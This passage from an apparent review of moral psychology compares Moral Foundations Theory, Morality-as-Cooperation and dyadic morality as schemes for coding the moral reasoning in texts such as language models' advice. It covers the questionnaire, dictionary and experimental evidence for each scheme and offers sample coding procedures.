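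Later studies have mostly been favourable. The six factors fitted well in a sample of 1,099 people in Türkiye, and *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) found adequate reliability in four studies. But two old problems have reappeared. Musa and colleagues cite evidence that loyalty divides into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country, and plan to test this in Germany. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* reanalysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and found only weak support for grouping the six foundations into individualizing and binding.

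Good evidence supports splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. Atari and colleagues define equality as concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as concern that people get rewards in proportion to their merit or contribution. Across the 19 countries, correlations between the two averaged only 0.21 and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In many countries, how much someone values equality only weakly predicts how much they value proportionality.

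In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) found that proportionality and equity were distinct from the original five foundations in two American samples of 1,499 people each.

The two kinds of fairness also have different political associations. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Decoding morality across cultures* that liberals in the MFQ-2 study scored higher on care and equality, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Musa and colleagues accordingly place proportionality among the binding foundations. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* instead describes it as a bridge between liberals and conservatives, since both value it.

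A single fairness label does not capture this difference in text. Suppose one model advises a manager to divide a bonus equally, and another advises giving most of it to whoever did most of the work. Both answers count as fairness. Someone who read high fairness scores as a sign of liberal morality could be wrong about the second model.

Splitting the label solves this problem but leaves some appeals to fairness without a category. All six equality statements in the MFQ-2 concern dividing money, rewards or resources, and none concerns an impartial trial or a broken promise. During development, Atari and colleagues found that some statements did not clearly belong to either half, including the statement that laws should treat everyone fairly. A coding scheme for advice probably needs a third label for fair procedure or an explicit rule for coding such passages.

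### Why these foundations and not others?

Better questions cannot settle whether the list contains the right foundations. Haidt and Joseph drew the first version of the list from five earlier works. According to Zakharin and Bates, the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that the theory gave too little basis for treating these particular concerns as foundational. Other critics want a shorter list because they think all the foundations reduce to harm. Still others want a different list, derived from types of cooperation.

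Haidt and Joseph replied in the same year. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) cites that reply for the point that MFT does not derive its domains from an underlying theory of cooperation. The theory's developers consider it reasonable to start without one. They collect moral concerns that recur across cultures, look for evolutionary explanations, and revise the list as evidence comes in. In 2009 they offered a prize for the best proposals for new foundations.

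By 2013, the theory's developers had also published five criteria for a foundation, summarized by Atari and colleagues. People must commonly raise the concern when judging how others treat third parties, and must react to violations with automatic feelings. The concern must also be widespread across cultures, show signs of innate preparation, and have an established evolutionary explanation.

The criteria address the objection that anything could go on the list, but they were proposed after most of the list existed. They also do not specify how finely to divide the foundations. For example, loyalty to family and loyalty to country could each meet all five criteria, or they could count as two forms of one foundation. The critics are therefore right that there is nothing special about the number five, but the individual categories can still be useful.

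Liberty shows how hard such standards are to apply. In Harper and Rhodes's exploratory analysis, the liberty questions mostly formed a factor of their own. Liberty scores also helped predict whether people intended to vote for Britain to leave the European Union, after allowing for political orientation and other variables, while traditionalism and compassion did not. These results are evidence that liberty is a separate concern. But the liberty questions were not very consistent with one another (internal consistency was 0.63 in the second sample), and adding them as a sixth factor made the model fit less well.

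One reason may be that liberty combines two concerns. Harper and Rhodes describe earlier research in which conservatives cared more about economic liberty, such as property rights, and liberals cared more about freedom from social norms. The MFQ-2 leaves out liberty.

The choice of categories changes results even when labelling is accurate. Suppose 100 of a model's answers appeal to care, 100 to fairness and 200 to personal freedom. Under the five-foundation scheme, care and fairness each have a 50 per cent share, and the most common value is missing. Adding liberty reduces each share to 25 per cent. The shares alone don't show what the scheme has left out. An "other moral reason" label would reveal the gap if researchers reported how often coders used it and read some of the passages given that label.

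### Do foundations shape politics or follow it?

MFT became famous largely because it seemed to explain political disagreement. In that explanation, people become conservatives because they feel strongly about loyalty, authority and sanctity. But foundation scores would correlate with ideology in the same way if people adopted a political side first and then learned which moral statements their side endorses.

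Two studies by political scientists favour the second explanation. According to Zakharin and Bates, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that MFQ scores were not stable over time and showed no sign of being heritable. Hatemi and colleagues (2019) found that political orientations were more stable than foundation scores and concluded, in a passage that Harper and Rhodes quote, that the foundations are "more likely a product of political orientations rather than the reverse".

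Part of what looks like a conservative concern for loyalty may come from asking about groups that conservatives like. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which liberals readily endorsed loyalty when the questions concerned a labour union instead of a country. Zakharin and Bates describe another in which adding partisan cues to MFQ questions shifted people's agreement towards their own side.

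Defenders reply that an unreliable questionnaire gives unstable scores even when the underlying concern is steady, so the MFQ's poor reliability may explain some of the instability. They also argue that low heritability does not refute an innate basis, because heritability measures the role of genes in differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers at birth, yet most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents.

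MFT also holds that culture revises the innate first draft of morality, and political parties are part of culture. Atari and colleagues cite research in which MFQ scores predicted people's positions on contested issues even after controlling for ideology, age, gender and religious attendance, so the scores reflect more than political identity.

These replies defend the claim that moral concerns have an innate basis much better than they defend the claim that differences in those concerns make people liberal or conservative.

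A meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of the correlation between moral foundations and political orientation. Atari and colleagues cite it as a replication of the usual pattern among American liberals and conservatives, but Zakharin and Bates report that the correlations were close to zero in Black samples. The pattern therefore holds in many groups but not all. Pooling correlations also cannot show whether people's moral foundations or their politics came first.

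This makes it risky to infer a model's political position from its moral vocabulary. An answer that praises workers for refusing to cross a picket line appeals to loyalty, but few readers would call it conservative. A researcher who finds that one model uses more loyalty language than another should check which groups the answers mention, and can also pose the same dilemma about a union, an employer, a country and a friend. If the model appeals to loyalty only when the group is a country, its loyalty score reflects its treatment of patriotism more than its treatment of loyalty in general.

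### Evidence from the brain

Brain imaging offers some evidence, independent of questionnaires, that the foundations are distinct. Hopp and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of behaviour that violated different foundations or only social conventions. Moral violations of all kinds engaged regions that people use to think about other minds. But patterns of activity across the cortex differed between foundations, and people's political orientation affected the responses.

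The brain activity shared across the foundations fits the view that moral judgments have much in common, while the differing patterns count against treating the foundations as five names for exactly the same process. The differing patterns do not show that the brain has five moral modules, or that five is the right number. Descriptions of a disloyal soldier and of a disgusting meal differ in imagery and emotion as well as in the moral rule broken, and any of these differences could help separate the patterns. Dividing loyalty into loyalty to family and loyalty to country might also produce two distinguishable patterns.

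The same difficulty arises with text classifiers. A classifier that reliably separates loyalty texts from sanctity texts has found a real difference, but it could be a difference in subject matter, with soldiers and flags in one set and food and sex in the other.

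## Coding text by types of cooperation

Unlike MFT, Morality-as-Cooperation (MAC) derives its categories from a theory, which the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry set out in 2016. Curry argues that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. If so, each type of problem should give rise to its own type of moral value, so MAC has one category for each type of problem.

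### Seven problems and their solutions

MAC takes its problems of cooperation from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both players can gain in a nonzero-sum game, unlike a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. MAC predicts that people will approve of behaviour that secures the joint gain. Curry and colleagues identify at least seven types of cooperation.

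The first problem is how to allocate resources to family. A gene for helping relatives can spread even when helping is costly, because the relatives may carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton's condition is:

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so helping a brother is a net genetic benefit if the helper loses one unit of fitness and the brother gains three (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1). In MAC, this explains why people see caring for relatives as a duty, and neglect and incest as wrong.

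Groups face coordination problems, in which everyone gains by acting together but has to know what the others will do. Drivers, for example, are safe if they all keep left or all keep right. People solve such problems with conventions, leaders and badges of membership, so MAC predicts that they will value loyalty, unity and conformity, and condemn betrayal.

Reciprocity solves the problem of free riders, who accept other people's help and give nothing back. Suppose two people each get 3 points if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, refusing to help always gets a person more points. But if the other person helps first and then copies their partner's last move, someone who always refuses gets 14 points over ten rounds (5 + 9 × 1), and someone who always helps gets 30. Trust, gratitude, forgiveness and revenge all support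 such exchanges.

The other four types settle conflicts over resources. Suppose two people want something worth 4 points to either of them, and the loser of a fight over it suffers an injury that takes away 10 points. If they fight and each wins half the time, each loses 3 points on average. If they share a rule about who gives way, and each gives way half the time, each gains 2 points on average.

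One such rule relies on signs of strength or status. The stronger party displays bravery or generosity ("heroism" in MAC), and the weaker party shows respect or humility ("deference"). Another rule lets whoever had the thing first keep it, which explains property rights and the ban on theft. If the thing can be divided, the two parties can also share it ("fairness").

Fairness in game theory doesn't quite match the everyday idea. In the bargaining models that MAC draws on, people divide a resource in proportion to their bargaining power, so they get equal shares only if they have equal power. But most people would call it unfair if a landlord kept a disputed deposit because the tenant couldn't afford a lawyer. Coders should therefore code this type by the virtues that Curry and colleagues list for it (fairness, impartiality and equality), not by the solution to the bargaining game.

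### Coding a text with the seven types

A coder using MAC identifies the cooperation problem that each moral reason addresses. The sample sentences below are invented, and the coding rules follow from the definitions of the cooperation types.

| Type | Sample sentence | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Family | "Your mother is ill, so visiting her comes first." | The reason must be kinship. Friends count towards group. |
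| Group | "Don't let the team down the week before the final." | The duty comes from membership, whatever the others have done for the person. |
| Reciprocity | "She covered your shifts last year, so cover hers now." | The reason is a past favour or injury, a promise or a debt. |
| Heroism | "Speak up, even if it costs you your job." | The text must praise courage or generosity. Safe, cheap help doesn't count. |
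| Deference | "She is the head surgeon, so follow her instructions." | The reason is someone's rank or authority. Following a custom because everyone does counts towards group. |
| Fairness | "You both want the spare room, so take turns." | People have competing claims that nobody has settled yet. |
| Property | "The bike is his, so ask before you use it." | Somebody already owns or holds the thing. |

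When a sentence seems to fit two types, it helps to imagine changing one fact and check which reasons still hold. An example is "He's your brother, and he lent you the deposit for your flat." The listener would still owe him the money if they weren't related, and would still have a duty to him as a brother if he had lent nothing, so the sentence counts towards both reciprocity and family.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) places friendship under group, so the claims of the burglar's best friend belong there. Those claims would also count towards reciprocity if the friend had once paid the witness's rent.

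MAC has no category for harm in general. In the questionnaire study, Curry and colleagues argue that people judge a harm by its effect on cooperation. Murder is wrong because it breaks an implicit agreement not to use force, but punishment and self-defence can be right even though they also hurt people. They treat disgust similarly. Avoiding rotten fruit is not a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering your mouth is wrong because it puts other people's health at risk. A coder following MAC therefore labels a harm by the cooperative rule it breaks. If it breaks none of the seven, the coder needs an "other moral reason" label.

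The earlier advice about a brother who steals at work would be labeled family for the wrong of betraying a brother, property for the theft and deference for the legal requirement to report it. The harm to his coworkers has no separate label. Another coder might label the legal requirement as group, because the law is a convention that everyone follows, so the instructions should specify in advance which label to use. The basic MAC prompt that Chen and colleagues used gives the language model only the names of the seven types and leaves such decisions to the model.

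### Do all societies value the seven types?

MAC predicts that people in every society regard these seven types of behaviour as good. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the prediction on 600 ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, a stratified random sample from a large archive. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs that had the archive's labels for ethics or norms, or that contained moral keywords. Trained coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven types as morally good or bad.

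The coders made 962 such observations, and in 961 of them people regarded the cooperative behaviour as good. In the one exception, people admired open theft because it displayed dominance. Property appeared as a value in 90 per cent of the societies, and family, group and reciprocity each appeared in over 70 per cent. Deference appeared in 58 per cent, heroism in 53 per cent and fairness in only 15 per cent. Ethnographers may not have written about fairness even where people valued it, so the low figure does not refute the theory.

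This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but much weaker evidence that morality consists only of cooperation, because the coders looked only for the seven types. Just 761 of the paragraphs showed whether people approved of any of these types. The other 2,699 may have described different values, or customs that nobody judged.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) later reported some apparent counter-examples from the same archive. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Others described Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun who admired young men for daring thefts. Alfano and colleagues think these cases mostly show one value competing with another, such as heroism with property. That explanation fits the thefts well, because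 the admirers praised the thieves' courage, but it fits the !Kung less well, because the ethnographer describes violent-tempered and proud men as misfits among them.

### Do people's answers form seven groups?

Curry and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire to test whether the seven types are separate concerns. They asked 1,392 British adults how relevant 57 considerations were to their moral decisions, and how far they agreed with 97 statements. They then kept three considerations and three statements for each type.

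Both sets of answers formed the seven predicted groups. In a direct test, the seven-factor model fitted the relevance ratings acceptably, but its comparative fit index for the statements was too low. In a new sample of 469 Americans, the relevance ratings again formed seven groups, but the statements formed only five.

The MFQ did worse in another British sample of 1,042 people, whose relevance ratings formed three groups instead of five. But this comparison favoured the new questionnaire, because its questions were chosen from a much larger pool using answers from the same people on whom the model was first tested. The American sample gives a fairer test. Its evidence for seven separate concerns is good in the relevance ratings but mixed in the statements people endorse.

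Researchers have so far learned little about politics from the questionnaire. In *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024) tested nine hypotheses on existing survey data from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands, and ran a further check on an international sample of Reddit users. Conservatism was consistently related to deference. They also found some support for separating family from group, and fairness from reciprocity, because the two in each pair related differently to political orientation. They found no support for most of the other hypotheses.

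Van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute this largely to poor model fit and measurement error in the political scales, so the result is not strong evidence against MAC. Still, it leaves researchers little basis for inferring a language model's politics from how often it appeals to property or heroism.

### The expert-made dictionary, MAC-D

Alfano and colleagues built MAC-D to extend the ethnographic study to more societies than people could code by hand. They started in 2020 by brainstorming words and phrases for the virtues and vices of each type of cooperation, with suggestions from five colleagues who knew the theory. They left out "own" because it also occurs in phrases such as "her own family". The resulting list had 371 virtue entries and 148 vice entries.

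They then searched WordNet, a database of related English words, for more candidates. The search produced many mistakes, such as synonyms for "member" in the sense of male genitalia. Two authors independently judged whether each candidate belonged, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.70 for virtues and 0.65 for vices).

The final lists have about 3,000 entries in total. The shortest, for fairness vices, has 35, and the longest, for group virtues, has 477. They include phrases such as "split the difference" and "break her promise", which single-word lists miss. Some entries are still doubtful. "Paternoster", a prayer, is on the family list, and "shame" is on the list of heroism vices.

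The family list also contains plain kinship words. A model that repeats "your brother" from the question can therefore score on family even if it advises against helping him. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that MAC-D, like the MFT word lists, does not distinguish approval from disapproval.

MAC-D was checked against the hand-coded labels for 2,436 paragraphs from the original 60 societies. For every type of cooperation, the matching word list was the best predictor of the human label, so the lists pick up different things. Using the scores to predict whether a type was present gave the right answer about 80 per cent of the time. But each type appeared in only about 3 per cent of the paragraphs on average, so always predicting that a type was absent would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

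Family was one of the more successfully predicted types. The coders had found it in 138 paragraphs, and the prediction identified 110 of those. It also flagged 469 paragraphs in which the coders had not found family, so about four in five flagged paragraphs were false positives. Labelling every paragraph "no family" would have been correct for about 94 per cent of them.

The errors add up when Alfano and colleagues count the societies in which a value appears at least once:

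| Type | Societies with the value, hand-coded (%) | Same societies, predicted from MAC-D (%) | Agreement on paragraphs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 0.25 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 0.10 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 0.21 |
| Heroism | 53 | 92 | 0.13 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 0.08 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 0.23 |

The gap for heroism arises partly because MAC-D includes generosity in its definition, while the earlier coders looked only for bravery. No such difference in definition explains the gap for fairness.

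Alfano and colleagues then applied MAC-D to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. They predicted that each value was present in 74 to 90 per cent of societies, except fairness, which they predicted in 47 per cent. Differences between regions were small. Since word frequencies were similar in the original and added societies, they infer that MAC-D overcounts by about the same amount in both, and that the values are therefore about equally common in both. This is plausible, but the errors could differ even if the word frequencies are similar. Hand-coding a sample from the 196 added societies, which they suggest as further work, would test the inference.

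The rarity of the categories may be the biggest practical problem in coding machine text. If a type occurs in 3 per cent of answers, a random sample of 200 contains only about six examples. Researchers also can't use MAC-D to show that a model appeals to family more than to fairness, because its word lists differ in length and in how common their words are. Alfano and colleagues therefore advise comparing only scores for the same type across texts.

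### The crowd-sourced dictionary, eMACD

In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025), Malik, Youk and colleagues replaced the experts' choices with annotations from a crowd of readers, collected through a web platform called the Moral Narrative Analyzer. The accompanying program, eMACDscore, gives a text a probability and a sentiment score for each of the seven types.

Malik and colleagues compared eMACD with earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in ten validation analyses. The texts included news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media posts and films. eMACD did better in most of the analyses.

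That is a reason to prefer eMACD to MAC-D for MAC coding, but it does not settle which theory is better. The two crowd-sourced dictionaries differ in their annotations as well as their categories. In any test that uses the scores to predict something else, seven scores also have an advantage over five. A fairer test would have the same readers annotate the same texts under both schemes.

Malik and colleagues also had a stake in the result. Their team includes Curry, who created the theory, along with Alfano and Cheong. But it also includes Frederic Hopp and René Weber, who had earlier helped build the eMFD, a product of Weber's laboratory described in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021). Hopp and Weber's involvement makes a careless or hostile use of the eMFD less likely, but a comparison by people who built neither dictionary would carry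 more weight.

CHARM, Fu and Rizoiu's classifier for MFT labels, combines MFT and MAC. For each of the seven MAC types, it multiplies eMACD's probability by its sentiment score. It then learns how much weight to give each of the seven products when predicting each of the ten MFT labels (a virtue and a vice for each foundation). Fu and Rizoiu found that removing this component lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.50 on short scenarios of wrongdoing, a larger drop than on debate arguments.

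Fu and Rizoiu regard the two theories as largely complementary, and the result fits that view. Information about cooperation clearly helps CHARM predict what annotators call care or loyalty. But some of the benefit may come from the sentiment scores, which would help separate virtues from vices under any theory. Replacing the seven results with a single overall sentiment score would show how much MAC itself contributes.

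### What the seven types leave out

Care is the most serious omission for anyone who codes models' advice. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse consider it too generic because it covers help that people give for different reasons, such as kinship or an expected return. But some care fits none of these. Advice to take an injured bird to a vet, for example, is based on the bird's suffering and involves no relative, group or debt. A coder can put generosity towards strangers under heroism, but only by treating ordinary kindness as a display of status. The possible harm to others from the burglary, which o3-mini's output included as a reason, also has no clear place among the seven types.

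*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of research on moral judgment, makes a similar point about purity, objecting that MAC neglects the role of disgust. Curry and colleagues' own data support the objection to some extent. The British adults who took the MFQ rated purity at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, about the same as loyalty (3.8) and authority (3.9). Curry and colleagues concede that the relevance of purity "remains to be explained". In their defense, purity did not form a group of its own in the relevance ratings, which is a reason to doubt that it is a single concern. Coders must still assign appeals to purity to some category.

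The main reply to such gaps is that the seven types combine, like elements, into "moral molecules". Filial piety combines family and deference, and honour combines reciprocity and heroism. Fraternity extends family to a group, and primogeniture, the eldest child's right to inherit, joins family to property. Seven elements allow 120 combinations of two or more, even without varying the proportions.

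Molecules are useful in coding because they give a reason to put several labels on one passage and to report which labels occur together. They are less convincing as a defence of the theory, because with so many combinations available, a defender can probably find one for almost any value after the fact. The idea would be easier to test if its supporters predicted which combinations people will and won't treat as moral. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* page still lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty as unexplained, and raises the question of whether there might be more to morality than cooperation.

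Even coders who know the theory can disagree about which type applies. In *Seek First the Kingdom of Cooperation*, Söderholm, Nikki and colleagues (2025) had five people with expertise in biblical studies code 102 passages from the Greek text of the Sermon on the Mount. All seven types appeared, with reciprocity and deference the most prominent, but the coders disagreed substantially. Each interpreted the text in a consistent, personal way, so more careful work would not have removed the differences.

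The command to turn the other cheek shows how this can happen. Coders could classify it as deference because the victim submits, as reciprocity because the victim forgives, or as heroism because enduring the blow takes strength. Söderholm and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the Sermon's metaphors and ambiguity. A model's advice about a stolen bicycle is much plainer, and coders may well agree more about it. But the study didn't compare the Sermon with plainer texts or MAC with another scheme, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the Sermon and how much from MAC.

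## Coding text by perceived harm

MAC has no category for harm, whereas the theory of dyadic morality makes harm the basis of moral judgment in general. According to the theory, an act seems wrong to the degree that it resembles an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (the one acted upon). Gray, Young and Waytz set out the theory in 2012. Schein and Gray revised it in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) and conceded that the earlier claims had gone beyond the evidence.

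Schein and Gray illustrate the idea with an invented verb. People who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" think the man did something immoral, even though they don't know what gishing is. The sentence contains an agent, an intention and a suffering child. No moral dictionary lists "gished", but a coder who looks for agents and patients would still notice the sentence.

### What counts as harm

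The theory's definition of harm is narrower than the everyday one in that it requires an intentional agent. If arsenic poisons a town's water, the residents suffer whether the arsenic occurs naturally or comes from an old mine, but people might see a company as having harmed the residents only if it comes from the mine.

In another respect the definition is much wider, because it covers whatever people perceive as harm. Agents can include corporations and gods, and patients can include animals, future generations, the environment and the dead. In Schein and Gray's example from India, Brahmans consider it highly immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that the son's vegetarian diet purifies his father's "death pollution", and that breaking it condemns the father's soul to eternal suffering. A coder using MFT would probably label this rule as sanctity,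 but people who hold the belief see the father as a victim.

Harm also comes in degrees. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face, but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because they think a one-year-old can't plan much and an ant can't feel much. The link between act and damage matters too. People think it worse to poison an opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts in it than to keep quiet while the opponent orders one.

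Schein and Gray add a broken norm and negative feeling as ingredients of moral judgment. Someone who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. Schein and Gray argue that people still don't condemn this the way they condemn immoral acts, because it has no victim.

On this view, MFT's foundations are names for kinds of values. Conservatives treat patriotism and chastity as moral matters because they see harm in violations of them, and liberals mostly don't see that harm. Loyalty and sanctity can still be useful labels for text, but they don't correspond to separate mechanisms in the mind.

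### Do people see victims in "harmless" wrongs?

The best-known evidence against the theory comes from an unpublished study that Haidt and colleagues circulated in 2000. They described acts such as secret, loving, consensual incest between siblings and told participants that nobody was harmed. Participants still condemned the acts but struggled to explain why, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Many psychologists concluded that people have a sense of purity independent of harm.

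Schein and Gray reply that the researchers considered the acts harmless, but the participants didn't. In an earlier study of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 59 per cent named someone whom consensual incest would harm, 64 per cent thought it deserved punishment, and 45 per cent judged it wrong everywhere. Schein and Gray see in these figures a close match between perceived harm and condemnation. But at least 5 per cent must have favoured punishment without naming a victim, and the true share could be much higher, since the totals don't show which people gave both answers.

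Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) tested the assumption of harmlessness by repeating the incest scenario and asking participants how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would have no bad consequences. Participants rejected that premise, and kept rejecting it in interviews even when the researchers argued for it. This seriously weakens dumbfounding as evidence for harmless wrongs, because the participants were not judging the harmless act the researchers had in mind.

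In experiments by Schein and Gray in 2015, people judged issues such as pornography at least as quickly for harm as for immorality. This is evidence against a reply open to defenders of MFT, that people condemn the act first and invent the victim afterwards, because judgments of harm should then take longer than judgments of wrongness. People classed murder and rape as harmful in about 600 milliseconds, adultery and abuse in about 700, prostitution and lying in about 800, and disrespect and gossip in about 850. The times for immorality followed the same order, even after the researchers controlled for how negative each act seemed in general.

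These times show that people can see harm without slow reasoning, but not that they see harm before they judge an act wrong, since a fast judgment of wrongness could produce an equally fast impression of harm. Dyadic morality predicts influence in both directions. Perceived harm makes an act look wrong, and an act that looks wrong leads people to perceive a victim, a process called dyadic completion. A correlation between harm and wrongness therefore fits both dyadic morality and the view that people add the harm after judging the act wrong.

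Schein and Gray also asked people for an example of something morally wrong, and over 90 per cent gave a harmful act such as murder or abuse. This is good evidence that harm is the most typical kind of wrong, but weaker evidence about less typical kinds. People may consider an act wrong even if they wouldn't give it as an example, just as they consider a penguin a bird even though most would probably not choose it when asked to name one.

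### The dispute over purity

Researchers who defend a separate purity foundation (another name for sanctity) look for ways people judge impure acts differently from harmful ones. In one such study, from 2011, Young and Saxe found that whether the act was deliberate or accidental made less difference to how strongly people condemned incest than to how strongly they condemned murder.

Gray and Keeney objected in 2015 that such comparisons confound the kind of act with its severity and strangeness. People rate murder as more harmful and more immoral than incest, so intent has more room to change how harshly they judge it. The purity scenarios in this literature also tend to be strange, involving sex with corpses or masturbation while cuddling a teddy bear, and strangeness itself breaks norms. A fair comparison needs impure and harmful acts that are equally severe and strange.

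Rottman and Young (2019) varied how often a wrong was done and how large it was. Judgments of harmful acts, such as violence, depended heavily on both, while judgments of impure acts, such as sacrilege, changed relatively little. Young had helped to write the 2012 statement of dyadic morality, which these results challenge. A later experiment dealt with the objection about strangeness by adding harmful acts that were also weird. Judgments of these acts depended on magnitude, as with ordinary harmful acts, but judgments of impure acts again did not.

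That is the strongest evidence here for treating purity as distinct. Dyadic morality could explain it if believers think a single sacrilege damages a soul as much as ten would. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how much harm they perceive at each dose. If perceived harm rises with the dose but condemnation doesn't, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Suicide is a difficult case because the agent and the patient are the same person. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) argued in an exchange with Gray that purity influences people's judgments of suicide more than harm does (*Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*).

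Another dispute concerned Scott, Inbar and Rozin's study of "absolutist" opponents of genetically modified food, who said they would want to prohibit it whatever its risks and benefits. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and found that perceived risk explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. The original team objected that the reanalysis used only 366 of the 803 participants and controlled for anger, which reduces the apparent influence of disgust because the two are correlated. Even with anger included, they put the ratio at 5.4. Both analyses found that risk predicted far more of the variation than disgust, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the choice of model.

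Harm alone may also fail to explain why people condemn an act. People don't usually object when a dentist causes pain, for example. In studies where people rated acts on several qualities at once, perceived injustice was strongly related to condemnation, and impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. Schein and Gray allow for mitigating circumstances such as self-defence and accept that norms and emotions can amplify a moral judgment, but they hold that an act normally needs some perceived harm to count as a moral matter.

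MFT's developers maintain a list of studies that distinguish sanctity from harm, grouped by four kinds of difference. These differences are evidence against the claim that impure acts are just milder or stranger harms. They don't show that sanctity is a single thing, and the questionnaire evidence gives reason to doubt that it is.

### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Critics have long complained that dyadic morality is too vague. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected to the claim that a perceived agent and patient are the "essence" of morality, because "essence" does not refer to any particular psychological process. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, defenders of MFT agreed that dyadic morality would replace more complicated theories if it were true, but objected that it defines harm too broadly.

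The objection is serious. If someone condemns flag-burning but says that nobody suffers from it, a supporter of the theory could answer that the person sees damage to the nation. If an answer like this is always available, no judgment can count against the theory.

Negligence raises a related difficulty, because a careless person doesn't intend any damage. Pizarro and Tannenbaum argued in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy* that the simple picture of an agent harming a patient may not explain all the blame people assign. Schein and Gray reply that people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because they imagine what could have happened. That is plausible, but it widens "harm" again to include damage that someone might have caused.

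The theory is testable if researchers ask participants how harmful an act seems, instead of deciding for them. Schein and Gray predict that these ratings will track condemnation, and that exceptions will be rare, unstable and hard to maintain without effortful reasoning. A purity violation that people reliably condemn but rate as harmless, even under time pressure, would count against the theory, though Schein and Gray don't say how many such exceptions would be too many.

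Recent work puts more weight on who people think can be harmed. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2024), Gray and Pratt reviewed ethnographic and psychological research and argued that perceptions of harm are built from universal elements, such as intention, causation and suffering, but depend on cultural context. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues ran twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability", people's beliefs about who is especially open to mistreatment. The targets formed four clusters: the environment, the divine, the powerful and the "othered". Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread.

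These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. This result is useful, but the MFQ's low reliability makes it fairly easy to outperform. More importantly, Womick and colleagues changed people's assumptions experimentally, and those people's moral evaluations changed as a result. This supports the claim that the assumptions affect at least some moral judgments, which a correlation alone could not establish. Harm also matters under MFT, however, so the experiment doesn't show that harm underlies every other moral concern.

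### A procedure for coding harm

A coder can record whom a text presents as harming whom without settling this dispute, because that information is useful even if some moral judgments have nothing to do with harm. The procedure below applies the theory's definition to text, and its numerical scales are suggestions.

The unit is a single moral judgment, meaning a claim that some act is right, wrong, required or forbidden. One answer may contain several. For each, the coder notes the act and the verdict, then fills in six fields:

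| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Who acts, or "unnamed" |
| Intention | Deliberate, careless, accidental or unclear |
| Damage | What the patient loses or suffers, rated from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) |
| Patient | Who or what is on the receiving end, or "none" |
| Vulnerability | How defenceless the text makes the patient out to be, from 0 to 3 |
| Harm | Stated, implied, denied or absent |

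The last field needs a strict rule. Harm is stated if the text names both a patient and some damage, implied if it names only one of them, and absent if it names neither. These invented sentences show how the rule works:

| Sentence | Patient | Damage | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He cheated a widow out of her rent money." | The widow | Lost money | Stated |
| "Don't lie to your manager." | The manager | Not named | Implied |
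| "Marrying your cousin is just wrong." | None | Not named | Absent |
| "It's fine, because nobody gets hurt." | None | Ruled out | Denied |

A list of care and harm words cannot replace this rule. It would ignore the negation in the last sentence, count earthquake victims even though they have no agent to blame, and miss a son who condemns his father's soul by eating chicken.

The earlier advice about a thieving brother contains three judgments. In "It would be wrong to betray your brother," the listener is the agent and the brother is the patient, but no damage is named, so harm is implied. In "The theft hurts his coworkers," the brother is the agent, the coworkers are the patients, and the harm is stated. The legal duty to report has no patient or damage, so harm is absent.

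The brother is therefore a patient in one judgment and an agent in the next. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) reports seven studies in which people saw those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to it, and those who receive it as less capable of doing it. A coder who has decided that the brother is the culprit may overlook that he could also be a victim. Coders reduce this risk when they code each judgment separately and assign roles using only that judgment's words.

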